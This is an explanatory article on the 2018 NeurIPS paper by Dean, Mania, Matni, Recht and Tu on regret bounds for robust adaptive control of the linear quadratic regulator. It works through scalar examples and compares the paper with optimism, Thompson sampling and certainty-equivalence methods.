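# Robust adaptive control of the linear quadratic regulator: the 2018 regret bounds of Dean, Mania, Matni, Recht and Tu

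## Controlling a system while learning how it behaves

*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* is a 2018 paper by Sarah Dean, Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni, Benjamin Recht and Stephen Tu, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It studies the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering, in the case where the engineer does not know the system's equations and has to learn them while controlling it. The authors describe their algorithm as the first provably polynomial-time algorithm for this problem with a high-probability guarantee of sub-linear regret.

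Polynomial time means the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The high-probability guarantee applies to a single run. The user picks a failure probability δ, say 5%, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret measures how much worse the controller performs because the system is unknown, and the set-up below allows an exact definition. Earlier methods also had regret guarantees, but some required solving an optimization problem that nobody knew how to solve efficiently, and others relied on assumptions that a user could not check.

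### The regulator problem

At each time step k the system has a state x(k), a list of numbers such as the temperatures in a row of servers. The controller sets an input u(k), such as the power of the fans. The next state is

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k).

The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself and B how the input acts on it. The term w(k) is a random disturbance, in the 2018 paper independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w² in each coordinate. The controller has exact measurements of the state. Each step costs

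x(k)ᵀQx(k) + u(k)ᵀRu(k),

where the engineer chooses the positive definite matrices Q and R. Q sets a price on the state's distance from zero and R a price on effort. LQR is the problem of choosing the inputs so that the long-run average of this cost is as small as possible. The smallest achievable average is J*.

For known A and B the solution is classical. The best rule is a fixed linear feedback, u(k) = Kx(k), which uses the present state and ignores everything before it. To find K, one solves the Riccati equation for the matrix P,

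P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA,

and then sets K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA. The quantity xᵀPx is the additional future cost of being at x instead of at zero, and K picks the input that best trades effort now against that future cost. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, use the short formula that follows for the optimum: J* is σ_w² times the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries), because every fresh disturbance adds its own share of future cost.

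With the feedback in place, the system follows x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k) + w(k), so each later step multiplies the effect of a past disturbance by A + BK. A controller is stabilizing if that effect decays to zero, which happens exactly when every eigenvalue of A + BK has absolute value below 1. Otherwise the average cost is infinite, so a controller must be stabilizing before it makes sense to ask how good it is.

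### A system with one state

A system with one state and one input can illustrate most of what follows. The example here has a = 1.01, b = 1, q = 10, r = 1 and noise variance 1. It is one coordinate of the three-state test system in the 2018 paper, without the coupling between coordinates.

Without control, each step magnifies the state by 1% and the disturbances accumulate. Starting from zero, the state's standard deviation is about 18 after 100 steps and about 1,000 after 500. The Riccati equation for the optimal controller reduces to p² − 10.02p − 10 = 0, whose positive solution is p ≈ 10.93. The optimal gain is then about −0.925 and the closed-loop factor a + bK is about 0.085, so a single step removes more than 90% of any disturbance. The optimal average cost J* equals p.

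Every gain between −2.01 and −0.01 stabilizes this system, but the costs differ widely:

| Gain | Closed-loop factor | Average cost | Excess per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.925 | 0.085 | 10.93 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.21 | 11.13 | 0.20 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 13.85 | 2.92 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 58.2 | 47.3 |
| 0 | 1.01 | infinite | infinite |

### Regret

The regret after T steps is the total cost over those steps minus T times J*. It compares a controller that has to learn with one that had the right K from the start. Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2018), in *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, instead subtract the cost the optimal controller would have incurred over the same steps. They prove that the two definitions differ by at most order √T log T, which does not change the growth rate of a T^(2/3) bound.

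A controller that keeps the gain fixed at −0.5 has an expected regret of about 2.92T, which grows linearly, so the average excess cost per step never falls. Regret divided by T is the average cost minus J*, so when regret is sub-linear, the average cost approaches the optimum. The exponent of T in the regret bound determines how fast this bound on the excess shrinks. If regret is at most C·T^(2/3), the average excess is at most C/T^(1/3), and a run has to be a thousand times longer to shrink that bound tenfold. With regret of order √T, a run a hundred times longer is enough.

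The 2018 bound is Õ(T^(2/3)), which means that regret is at most a constant times T^(2/3) times some power of log T. The tilde indicates that the logarithmic factors are left out. Any power of log T eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T, so the exponent 2/3 determines the bound's long-run growth. The notation also omits the constant, which depends on the system and can be very large.

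Regret is also not an obvious measure for an engineer concerned with safety. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers asked why it is a proper metric for controllers of uncertain systems. The concern is reasonable, because a sum of costs can hide one dangerous excursion among many quiet steps. In the survey *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that regret uses as its benchmark a policy that performs well on average but may not have a comfortable stability margin. A low-regret guarantee therefore doesn't establish how the system behaves at its worst moments, and Dean and her co-authors prove stability separately.

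### Why learning costs something

An engineer cannot determine A and B from the record of a system run under a fixed feedback. If u(k) = Kx(k) at every step, the record obeys x(k+1) = (A + BK)x(k) + w(k), so A and B affect it only through the combination A + BK. Faradonbeh and colleagues point out that this closed-loop matrix is the most that anyone can estimate from such data. In the scalar example at its optimal gain, the pair a = 1.01, b = 1 and the pair a = 1.935, b = 2 both give a factor of 0.085, so no amount of data collected at that gain can distinguish them.

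This is harmless if the gain is right, but the gain can be wrong. For example, if the engineer estimates that a = 0.499 and b = 0.1, the optimal gain for those values is −0.568, and the predicted closed-loop factor is 0.499 − 0.0568, or 0.442. The same gain on the true system gives 1.01 − 0.568, which is also 0.442. Because the prediction is correct, every new observation fits the wrong model, and the engineer has no reason to revise it. The average cost is 12.83 instead of the optimal 10.93, so regret grows by about 1.90 per step indefinitely. Faradonbeh and colleagues show that such self-confirming estimates form a set of measure zero, so a suitable random perturbation avoids them, but some perturbation is necessary.

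The simplest one is exploration noise: the controller applies u(k) = Kx(k) + η(k), where η(k) is random and independent of the state. The input now varies for reasons unrelated to x, and a regression can tell the effect of B from that of A. (Changing the gain from time to time also helps. In the scalar case two different gains reveal two different values of a + bK, which is enough to solve for both unknowns.)

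In the example, noise of variance s² adds s² per step through control effort and another 10.93s² because it enters the state just as a disturbance does. At the optimal gain, the total is 11.93s² per step. If s² stays at 0.1, regret grows by about 1.19 per step indefinitely, so an algorithm must shrink the noise toward zero over time to achieve sub-linear regret.

If the noise fades too fast, however, the model stops improving and the gain stays wrong. Faradonbeh and colleagues show that, for a linear feedback policy, regret is of the same order as the sum over time of the squared differences between the inputs applied and those the optimal gain would have chosen in the same states, plus a term for the final state. In the scalar example, a gain that is off by 0.1 adds about 0.12 to the regret per step, and one that is off by 0.01 adds about 0.0012. Small errors therefore add little regret,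 but the engineer can reach them only through exploration, which adds regret of its own. Tsiamis and colleagues conclude more generally that an algorithm with low regret must generate sufficiently rich data as it runs. The main design choice in the 2018 algorithm is how fast to let the noise fade.

### Learning first, controlling afterwards

In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), the same five authors studied an easier version of the problem, in which learning ends before control begins. They called their method Coarse-ID control, where "ID" stands for identification, the engineering term for fitting a model to a system.

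The engineer first runs N short trials, each starting from x = 0 and using random Gaussian inputs. The engineer then uses least squares to find the estimates of A and B that best predict each next state from the previous state and input. States within a trial depend on earlier disturbances, which makes the estimation error harder to analyze, so the theorem assumes that the estimates use only the last transition of each trial. This discards most of the data but leaves N independent samples.

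Next comes a bound on the error of the fit. For a system with n states and d inputs, and inputs of variance σ_u², the error in B is with high probability at most

16(σ_w/σ_u)·√((n + 2d) log(36/δ)/N).

The bound for A has the same form, with a factor that is smaller when noise and inputs readily excite every direction of the state. Both errors shrink like 1/√N, but the constants in the bounds are large. For the scalar example with σ_u = 1 and δ = 5%, the bound on the error in b is about 71/√N, so guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take half a million trials. An ordinary regression confidence interval needs about 400. Dean and colleagues acknowledge this gap and propose the bootstrap for practical use. This method simulates many artificial data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and takes a high percentile of the resulting errors. In their experiments, bootstrap bounds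 were about twice the true error. The theorem's guarantee does not cover bootstrap bounds, and for critical systems Dean and colleagues refer readers to the proven ones.

The last step is to design a controller that tolerates the error. The ideal controller would minimize the worst cost over all systems within the error bounds, but finding it is computationally intractable. Dean et al. instead minimize an upper bound on the worst cost, which makes the controller somewhat more cautious. As long as the error bounds are valid, any controller this step produces stabilizes the true system.

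What does the caution cost? Let ε bound the errors in both A and B. Mania and colleagues restate the 2017 result as

J(K̂) − J* ≤ 10(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ J* ε + terms of order ε²,

where K̂ is the robust controller, K* the optimal gain, and Ψ the largest factor by which the optimally controlled system can amplify a disturbance signal. The excess cost is thus at most proportional to ε. The result applies only while ε is at most 1/(5(1 + ‖K*‖)Ψ). In the scalar example Ψ is about 1.09 and the limit on ε is about 0.095. At ε = 0.01 the guarantee is a cost no more than about 22% above the optimum. These are worst-case figures, and a controller built this way may do much better.

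An experiment in the same paper shows why one would accept such caution. The system had three weakly coupled states, each with the factor 1.01 of the scalar example, and a very small penalty on the state, with Q equal to 0.001 times the identity. In 100 repetitions of the identification, each using 60 trials of six steps, a controller designed as if the fitted model were exact stabilized the true system only about 80 times. It often beat the robust controllers when it did, but nothing in the design procedure gave warning of the failures. The robust procedure, by contrast, returns no solution when the error bounds are too wide.

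A scalar calculation shows that whether a model error causes these failures depends on the cost as well as on the dynamics. With q = 0.001 the optimal controller applies little input and leaves a closed-loop factor of about 0.97, close to the stability limit of 1. An engineer who estimates a as 0.95 instead of 1.01 believes that the system is stable without control, chooses a gain of about −0.009, and gets a true factor just above 1. With q = 10 the same mistake is harmless, since the gain is near −0.87 and the true factor near 0.14.

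Coarse-ID control leaves out the harder part of the problem, because it assumes that the engineer can reset the system to zero before every trial, doesn't count the cost of the trials, and stops learning after the design step. The 2018 algorithm needs an initial controller that already stabilizes the unknown system, and Dean and colleagues point to coarse-ID control, the 2017 procedure, as a way to find one. For the scalar system, any gain between −2.01 and −0.01 is stabilizing, so a coarse model is enough. They add that in practice one can also start without a controller and apply random inputs until the estimates are good enough for the robust design step to have a solution.

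## Planning for model error: the 2018 algorithm and its guarantee

The 2018 algorithm starts from a controller that stabilizes the system. It then repeatedly runs the current controller with exploration noise, refits the model, and designs a new controller that tolerates the remaining model error. In their 2017 paper, Dean and colleagues justify designing for this error by noting that an engineer who trusts the fitted model may do well with enough data, but that it is hard in practice to determine how much is enough. Classical robust control handles uncertain models, but Dean and colleagues know of no earlier result that bounds the loss in performance by the size of the model error, and a regret proof needs such a bound. In slides from a 2019 talk, Matni says that robustness both matters in practice and makes the theory tractable.

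In the survey *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht adds that the approach extends to control problems beyond LQR because the design step is an optimization problem. Recht also concedes that trusting the model seems to work quite well in industrial practice, and calls it a great open problem to find reasonable assumptions under which doing so stabilizes the system. The case for robust synthesis therefore depends more on its advance guarantee than on its typical performance.

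### Designing the response instead of the gain

The design step uses system level synthesis, a method that Wang, Matni and Doyle developed in 2016. It solves for matrices called system responses. Φx(k) gives the effect of a disturbance on the state k steps later, and Φu(k) gives its effect on the input. Under a fixed gain K, Φx(k) = (A + BK)^(k−1) and Φu(k) = KΦx(k). In the scalar example with gain −0.925, a unit disturbance produces the states 1, 0.085, 0.007, … and the inputs −0.925, −0.078, ….

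Responses have to agree with the dynamics, which means that

Φx(1) = I and Φx(k+1) = AΦx(k) + BΦu(k) for every k ≥ 1.

Every stabilizing linear controller produces decaying responses that satisfy these equations, and every decaying pair that satisfies them is produced by some controller. The equations are linear in Φx and Φu, whereas the state after k steps is not linear in K because it depends on the k-th power of A + BK. The LQR cost is σ_w² times the sum of the squared entries of all the response matrices, weighted by Q and R. The square root of that sum is the H2 norm of the weighted response. Minimizing this norm under linear constraints is a convex problem, so a solver can find the global optimum efficiently.

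### A certificate for the true system

The engineer has only the estimates Â and B̂, so the designed response Φ (Φx and Φu together) fits the wrong system. When the controller runs on the true one, each new state differs from the model's prediction by the disturbance w plus the model's own error, (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u. The controller reacts to the sum of the two, ŵ, as if all of it were disturbance. Since x and u are the designed responses to past values of ŵ, the sum satisfies

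ŵ = w − Δŵ, where Δ = (Â − A)Φx + (B̂ − B)Φu.

Solving for ŵ gives (I + Δ)^(−1)w, so the response on the true system is Φ(I + Δ)^(−1), which is the designed response Φ multiplied by a correction. The correction expands into the series I − Δ + Δ² − …, where each successive term accounts for the model error feeding back once more. The H-infinity norm of a response is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance signal. If this norm is below 1 for Δ, the series converges and the controller stabilizes the true system.

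Computing Δ requires knowing A and B, so Dean and colleagues bound it instead. If the errors in the estimates of A and B are each at most ε, the norm of Δ is at most √2·ε·‖Φ‖, where ‖Φ‖ is the H-infinity norm of the designed response. The engineer can compute this bound before running the controller.

For the scalar example, suppose that the model has a = 1.01 and b = 1 and that the gain is −0.925. Then ‖Φ‖ is √(1 + 0.925²)/(1 − 0.085), or about 1.49, and the certificate covers errors in a and b of up to about 0.475. The worst true system within that range has a = 1.485 and b = 0.525, and its closed-loop factor is 1.485 − 0.925 × 0.525, or about 0.999. The certificate is almost exact here, but for a gain close to zero it covers only about 70% of the error that the controller could withstand.

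The design step uses the same bound to limit the cost. If the norm of Δ is at most γ, the square root of the true cost is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the value computed from the model. The program minimizes this product. A response that has a low cost on the model but is sensitive to error has a γ near 1 and a large multiplier, so the program favours controllers with some margin for model error.

In the earlier example, an estimate of a = 0.95 for the system with a = 1.01 led to an unstable controller when q was 0.001. If the engineer knows that the errors are at most 0.06 and minimizes the robust objective, considering only constant gains for simplicity, the best gain is about −0.13. The true closed-loop factor is then 0.88, and the average cost is about 0.08, which is finite but nearly double the optimum of 0.044 achievable with perfect knowledge. With q = 10, the same procedure gives a gain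 near −0.935 and a cost within 0.1% of the optimum, because good control of that system already leaves a wide margin for error.

### The algorithm

The algorithm divides time into epochs, numbered i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each epoch is twice as long as the one before. In each epoch it does the following:

1. It runs the current controller and adds Gaussian exploration noise to every input. The noise variance equals σ_w² in the first epoch and then falls as T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the epoch.
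2. It fits Â and B̂ by least squares to the data from this epoch alone.
3. It computes an error bound ε, proportional to σ_w/σ_η times √((n + d)/T), where σ_η is the standard deviation of the exploration noise.
4. It solves the robust design problem for Â, B̂ and ε, and the solution becomes the controller for the next epoch.

The noise fades slowly, with its variance only halving after three doublings, when the epoch is eight times as long. The cost is high in the first epoch. In the scalar example, noise as strong as the disturbance raises it to more than twice the optimum.

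Step 4 as described so far has infinitely many unknowns, one pair of matrices for every k, so the algorithm keeps only the first F pairs and sets the rest to zero. A response that must end after F steps may not satisfy the dynamics exactly at the last step, so the program allows a small mismatch there and tightens the certificate to compensate. For a fixed γ, this is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which some matrices of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. An outer search then finds the best γ. The resulting controller has memory. It reconstructs recent disturbances from the states and applies the designed response to each, instead of multiplying the present state by a fixed gain.

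Dean and colleagues chose some of these settings to simplify the proof. In practice, they recommend using all the data collected so far and suggest that epochs that grow more slowly may work better.

### Stability across the switches

Switching between stabilizing controllers can destabilize a system with more than one state variable. For example, two controllers might give closed-loop matrices with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both matrices have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so the state decays to zero under either one alone. If they alternate at every step, the state grows about 4.5-fold every two steps.

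Long epochs prevent this. The design program requires the responses to stay below a fixed decaying curve, C_x ρ^k for the state, and the proof shows that the responses on the true system satisfy a similar bound with the same constants in every epoch. The first epoch is long enough for C_x ρ^T to be at most one half. The effect of each epoch's initial state therefore shrinks by at least half by the end of the epoch, when the state comes mostly from new noise. Dean and colleagues describe controlling the transients uniformly as the main difficulty of the proof. Earlier work avoided it by assuming that the true system lies in a known compact set.

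The design program must also have a solution every time. The proof shows that the optimal gain K*, although unknown, provides one if ε is small enough. One condition is the 2017 limit on ε, which is about 0.095 in the scalar example, a fifth of the error that the certificate covers at the optimal gain. The first epoch must be long enough to bring ε below such a threshold. From then on, each controller keeps the system stable, and stable operation with exploration noise yields good data. The next, longer epoch therefore gives a smaller ε, so the next program also has a solution.

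Each step in this chain can fail if the random noise is unusually unfavorable. The proof allows epoch i a failure probability proportional to δ/(i + 1)². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with suitable constants the whole infinite run succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ means a longer first epoch and larger error bounds, through logarithmic factors that the Õ notation hides. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of Dean and colleagues' paper complained that the algorithm takes δ as an input but never seems to use it.

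### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

Within an epoch of length T, regret has two main sources. At every step, exploration noise costs an amount proportional to its variance, and the robust controller's imperfection costs at most an amount proportional to ε. Leaving out constants, the regret of the epoch is at most

T·(σ_η² + ε), with ε ≈ 1/(σ_η√T).

The controller in use is computed from the previous epoch's data. That epoch was half as long, which changes only the constant. If the noise variance is T^(−α), the first term, for exploration, becomes T^(1−α), and the second, for model error, becomes T^((1+α)/2). With α = 0, the noise does not shrink, and it adds regret linear in T. With α = 1/2, exploration adds regret of only order √T, but the bound on regret from model error rises to T^(3/4). The two exponents are equal at α = 1/3, which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

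Summing over epochs doesn't change the exponent. Each epoch's bound is about 1.6 times the previous one, so the total is less than three times the last epoch's bound. The cost of a single run fluctuates around its expected value, but only by order √T. Mania and colleagues attribute the exponent to the linear dependence on ε, since the excess cost is quadratic in ε for a controller that treats the estimated model as exact.

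The same schedule determines how fast the algorithm learns. With σ_η proportional to T^(−1/6), the error ε falls as T^(−1/3), so a run a thousand times longer gives estimates ten times as accurate. Dean and colleagues note that optimism and Thompson sampling have no guarantee that their estimates converge to the true matrices.

The full regret bound, up to logarithmic factors and terms that grow more slowly, is

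(n + d)·C*⁴(1 + ‖K*‖)⁴(1 + ‖B‖)²·J*/(1 − ρ*)^16 · T^(2/3).

Here C* and ρ* are constants such that, under optimal control, at most C*ρ*^k of a disturbance is left after k steps. If ρ* is 0.9, the last factor in the constant is 10^16. Even if every other factor were 1, the bound on the average excess cost would fall below J* only after about 10^48 steps. Dean and colleagues call the dependence on 1/(1 − ρ*) an artifact of their analysis. The theorem establishes the rate of growth but gives almost no information about the regret of a run of realistic length.

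### A lower bound for this much exploration

Theorem 3.4 of the 2018 paper rules out proving a smaller exponent for the same algorithm. Data collected at a single gain cannot separate A from B. In the scalar example at the optimal gain, every observed pair (x, u) lies on a line of slope −0.925. To learn both a and b, the algorithm has to apply inputs off this line, and their differences from the optimal inputs add to the regret.

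The theorem measures excitation by the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of the matrices zzᵀ, where z stacks the state and the input. If this eigenvalue is at least f(T) with probability 1 − δ, expected regret is at least

½(1 − δ)·λ_min(R)·(1 + σ_min(K*)²)·f(T − T₀) − C₀,

where λ_min and σ_min are the smallest eigenvalue and singular value, and T₀ and C₀ are constants of the problem. In the 2018 algorithm, f(T) is about T times the noise variance, or T^(2/3). Its expected regret therefore grows at least that fast, up to logarithmic factors, and the exponent in the upper bound is exact for this noise schedule.

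The theorem doesn't rule out lower regret for an algorithm that explores less. The amount of exploration needed also depends on what the engineer already knows. If B is known, the engineer can recover A from the closed-loop matrix A + BK without adding noise, and *Controller Identifiability* (2026) cites regret bounds of order (log T)² for problems in which either A or B is known.

Dean and colleagues also argue that low regret limits how accurately an algorithm can estimate the model. If regret is of order T^α, excitation can be of at most about that order, which suggests that model error shrinks no faster than T^(−α/2). With regret of order √T, that would be T^(−1/4), slower than the T^(−1/3) of the 2018 algorithm. This limit on accuracy is partly conjecture, because the known result linking excitation to the best possible accuracy is for independent data, and data from a running system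 are dependent. *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2021) later proved a related trade-off for the final controller instead of the model. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most R, for any R between √T and T, the controller it returns has an expected excess cost of at least order 1/R. An engineer who wants the best controller at the end of a trial period should therefore accept more regret during it.

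### What the user has to supply

In their introduction, Dean et al. criticize earlier methods for assumptions that a user cannot verify, but their own algorithm takes C*, ρ* and ‖K*‖ as inputs. All three are properties of the optimally controlled system, which is unknown. One reviewer asked whether the algorithm needs the exact norm of the optimal controller, and another asked how to choose C_x, C_u and ρ when the dynamics are unknown. Dean et al. reply in the published version that the constants keep the algorithm consistent with an analysis that doesn't depend on the data, and that in practice one can estimate them from the data collected. No theorem in the paper covers the algorithm with estimated constants. Overestimates should be safe, since the constants enter the proof as upper bounds, but overestimating lengthens the epochs, and a user who doesn't know the system cannot be sure that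 a guess is high enough. The need for these constants seems to be the most serious gap between the theorem and a method an engineer could use.

The settings in the simulations are far from those in the theorem. The algorithm sets ρ to 0.999 + 0.001ρ*, and the proof requires C_x ρ^(F+1) to be at most one half. In the scalar example, meeting this requirement would take responses of more than 750 steps, even though the system removes over 90% of a disturbance in one step. The simulations used responses of 12 steps and a fixed γ of 0.98. The standard deviation of the noise fell as T^(−1/3) in the simulations, whereas in the theorem the variance falls at that rate.

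The initial controller is a milder requirement, but it must satisfy the same decay bounds as the later controllers as well as stabilize the system, so a barely stabilizing controller may not qualify. Recent work still needs some starting point. *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) begins from a good initial guess. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) assumes known bounds on the parameters and a known stable model that differs from the true system only in ways the input can offset.

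Two reviewers doubted that a polynomial-time algorithm would be fast enough in practice, since large semidefinite programs are hard to solve. One of them asked for a larger example and for results plotted against computing time. The published version states that the responses contribute on the order of F(n² + nd) unknowns, with F growing only logarithmically in T. It also explains that the search over γ works because the objective is quasi-convex and so has no false minima. However, the certificate adds a matrix of unknowns with n(F + 1) rows. With F = 12, that is 39 rows for three states and 1,300 rows, or about 850,000 distinct entries, for a hundred states. Recht reports solving the 2017 version for three states on a laptop in well under a second. The published comparison with other methods still uses a three-state system and plots regret against time steps, so it doesn't show how the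 method would perform on a large system.

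## The rival approaches: optimism, random sampling and trusting the estimate

In 2011 Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári proved a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a method based on optimism. This is lower than the 2018 algorithm's bound of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. But nobody knew how to run the optimistic method efficiently, and much of the later research has been about achieving the √T rate with an algorithm that engineers can use.

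### Optimism

Optimism means acting as if the true system were the one with the lowest optimal cost among those consistent with the data. At the start of each epoch, the method builds a confidence set around the least-squares estimate, finds the pair (A, B) in that set with the lowest optimal cost, and applies the optimal gain for that pair. It adds no exploration noise.

This is enough to escape from a self-confirming estimate. In the earlier example, an engineer with the estimate a = 0.499 and b = 0.1 keeps applying the gain −0.568. Every pair with a − 0.568b = 0.442 fits the resulting data equally well and predicts the same cost, 12.83, for that gain. But the gain is optimal only for the engineer's own estimate. Every other pair has a better gain, and therefore an optimal cost below 12.83. An optimistic method doesn't choose the engineer's wrong estimate, because it has the highest optimal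 cost of all these pairs.

Suppose the engineer also knows that b is between 0.1 and 2. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost, 10.61, is then a = 1.578 and b = 2, which gives a gain of −0.771. On the true system this gain produces a factor of 0.239 instead of the predicted 0.036, so the new data are inconsistent with the model. The true cost has dropped from 12.83 to 11.24.

The search is difficult because the optimal cost is not a convex function of A and B, so a local search can stop at a pair that does not minimize it. According to Dean and colleagues, the regret guarantee requires solving this problem to a precision of order 1/√T, and no implementation provably does so efficiently. The 2011 bound also grows exponentially with the dimension of the system. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* adds the objection that the state can become very large in practice, even though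 optimism is stable in theory.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the search with a random draw from the systems the data allow, then applies the optimal gain for the system drawn. Drawing from this confidence set is easy, but the analysis is harder because a random draw is only sometimes optimistic.

Abeille and Lazaric (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for Linear-Quadratic Control Problems*, proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3), the same exponent as in the 2018 paper. Their analysis has to balance the benefit of frequent draws, which produce more optimistic ones, against the regret added each time a draw changes the controller. Dean and colleagues point out that the proof covers only systems with a single state.

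Other papers claimed √T bounds on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over a family of possible systems. One of the proofs was incorrect. Another, by Ouyang and colleagues, assumes that the engineer knows a set of systems in which the optimal controller for any member stabilizes every other member. This assumption can fail even in one dimension. The optimal gain for a system with a = 1.01 and b = 1 is −0.925, but applying it to a system with a = 1.01 and b = 2.2 multiplies the state by −1.025 at each step, which is unstable. Dean and colleagues know of no tractable way to check the assumption for a given set.

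The multidimensional case stayed open until *Thompson Sampling Achieves Õ(√T) Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Kargin, Lale and colleagues, 2022) proved the √T rate. Its algorithm explores more in an early phase and follows a specific rule for when to update the controller.

### The 2018 simulations

Dean and colleagues compared their algorithm with three others on the slightly unstable three-state system, with Q equal to 10 times the identity and R equal to the identity. They implemented optimism with projected gradient descent, a local search that is not guaranteed to find the system with the lowest LQR cost. They implemented Thompson sampling by drawing uniformly from the confidence set. Nominal control, or certainty equivalence, designs the controller as if the estimated model were exact, and it used the same exploration noise as the robust method. Every run began with 100 steps of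 data collection under a stabilizing controller with added noise, and these steps did not count toward regret.

Over 500 runs, all four methods had very similar regret at both the median and the 90th percentile. The results were much the same for a second system with stronger instability and large transients. In these simulations, regret alone was therefore no reason to prefer robust synthesis, and nominal control needed far less computation.

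Dean and colleagues also computed, for each epoch, the average cost of using the current controller forever without further updates. By this measure, the robust controllers had lower costs than the others, and on the second system their advantage was clearest early in the run.

Regret may not reveal this difference. If a method applies a gain of zero to the scalar system for ten steps, starting from x = 0, the expected cost is about 475, compared with 109 for ten steps at the optimal average, so regret rises by about 366. If an engineer froze the same controller, its average cost would be infinite. Regret counts only the costs incurred during a run, so it can stay moderate as long as the method replaces bad controllers quickly. The frozen cost matters more to an engineer who may have to switch off the learning at short notice.

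The frozen cost isn't a neutral measure either. It leaves out exploration noise, which the robust and nominal methods add and the other two do not. It also measures Thompson sampling using a controller designed for a randomly drawn system, although an engineer who stopped learning would presumably use one designed for the best estimate. The comparison between robust and nominal control is fairer because both used the same noise schedule.

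These results call for caution for other reasons too. Where a method needed an error bound, Dean and colleagues supplied the true estimation errors, which an engineer would not know. They also ran the methods with inflated errors and found at most a modest increase in regret. They acknowledge that both test systems suit robust methods, since instability and a small penalty on control effort may hurt optimistic ones. The first system, however, looks fairly easy for nominal control. After 100 steps of unit-variance input noise, the typical error in an entry of B is about 0.1, and the scalar version of the system tolerates errors several times as large. The 2017 test system would have been harder because its state penalty is very small.

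The 2018 argument bounds regret only by T^(5/6) when the noise fades as fast as it did in the simulations, so it doesn't explain the low regret seen there. Dean and colleagues noticed that optimism and Thompson sampling, which added no noise, estimated the system about as accurately as their own method. They suggest that switching controllers provides more information than the theory accounts for.

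### An efficient form of optimism

Dean and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach √T regret. In *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret*, Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019) showed that one could, using a convex version of optimism.

Their unknown is Σ, the long-run covariance matrix of the state and input taken together. The average cost is linear in Σ, and the dynamics impose the linear constraint

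Σ_xx = (A B) Σ (A B)ᵀ + W,

where Σ_xx is the block for the state and W is the covariance of the disturbance. Minimizing the cost under this constraint is a semidefinite program, and the optimal gain is Σ_ux Σ_xx⁻¹, where Σ_ux is the covariance of input and state. In the scalar example the solution has a state variance of 1.007 and a covariance of −0.932, whose ratio is the familiar −0.925.

When only estimates of A and B are available, the program loosens the constraint, most of all in the directions where the data are least informative. If the initial estimates are accurate enough, the true optimal solution still satisfies the looser constraint, so the program's minimum is at most J*. This makes the method optimistic. The slack shrinks as data accumulate.

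Cohen and colleagues' algorithm also needs an initial stabilizing controller and known bounds on the size of the system matrices and on J*. It first runs that controller with noise for on the order of √T steps to get a good enough first estimate. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, calculate that the algorithm's regret bound can grow as the eighth power of the number of states.

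### Why trusting the estimate works

In the same year Mania, Tu and Recht, who co-wrote the 2018 paper with Dean and Matni, showed that the simplest method, certainty equivalence, also reaches √T regret. They proved that its excess cost is at most of order ε², whereas the 2017 bound for the robust controller is of order ε.

The proof has three steps. A model error of ε changes the solution P of the Riccati equation by at most order ε. The gain computed from P is then also wrong by order ε. Finally, the cost is flat around its minimum, so a small error in the gain has only a second-order effect. In the scalar case the excess cost is exactly

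J(K) − J* = s·(r + b²p)·(K − K*)²,

where s is the long-run variance of the state under the gain K.

The table shows the effect for an engineer who estimates a = 1.01 and b = 1 and applies the gain −0.925. In each row, the true a is ε above its estimate and the true b is ε below its estimate.

| Error ε | True a and b | Excess cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02, 0.99 | 0.004 |
| 0.05 | 1.06, 0.95 | 0.09 |
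| 0.10 | 1.11, 0.90 | 0.39 |
| 0.20 | 1.21, 0.80 | 1.91 |
| 0.40 | 1.41, 0.60 | 25.7 |

Doubling the error from 0.05 to 0.10 roughly quadruples the excess, consistent with the theorem for small errors. Doubling it from 0.20 to 0.40 makes the excess 13 times as large, because the error is getting close to ε ≈ 0.475, where this gain no longer stabilizes the system.

The quadratic rate changes the balance between exploration and model error. With exploration noise of variance σ_η², the regret of an epoch of length T is now at most of order

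T·(σ_η² + ε²), with ε² ≈ 1/(σ_η²T).

This is Tσ_η² + 1/σ_η². If the variance falls as T^(−1/2), both terms are of order √T. The engineer can let the noise fade faster than in the 2018 algorithm because the remaining model error adds less regret. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with observing earlier that certainty equivalence with fading noise has √T regret.

### Why √T is hard to beat

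Simchowitz and Foster proved that logarithmic regret is not possible for LQR in general, although Faradonbeh and colleagues had conjectured that it was. Regret that grows only logarithmically is often possible when the cost function has a single well-defined minimum.

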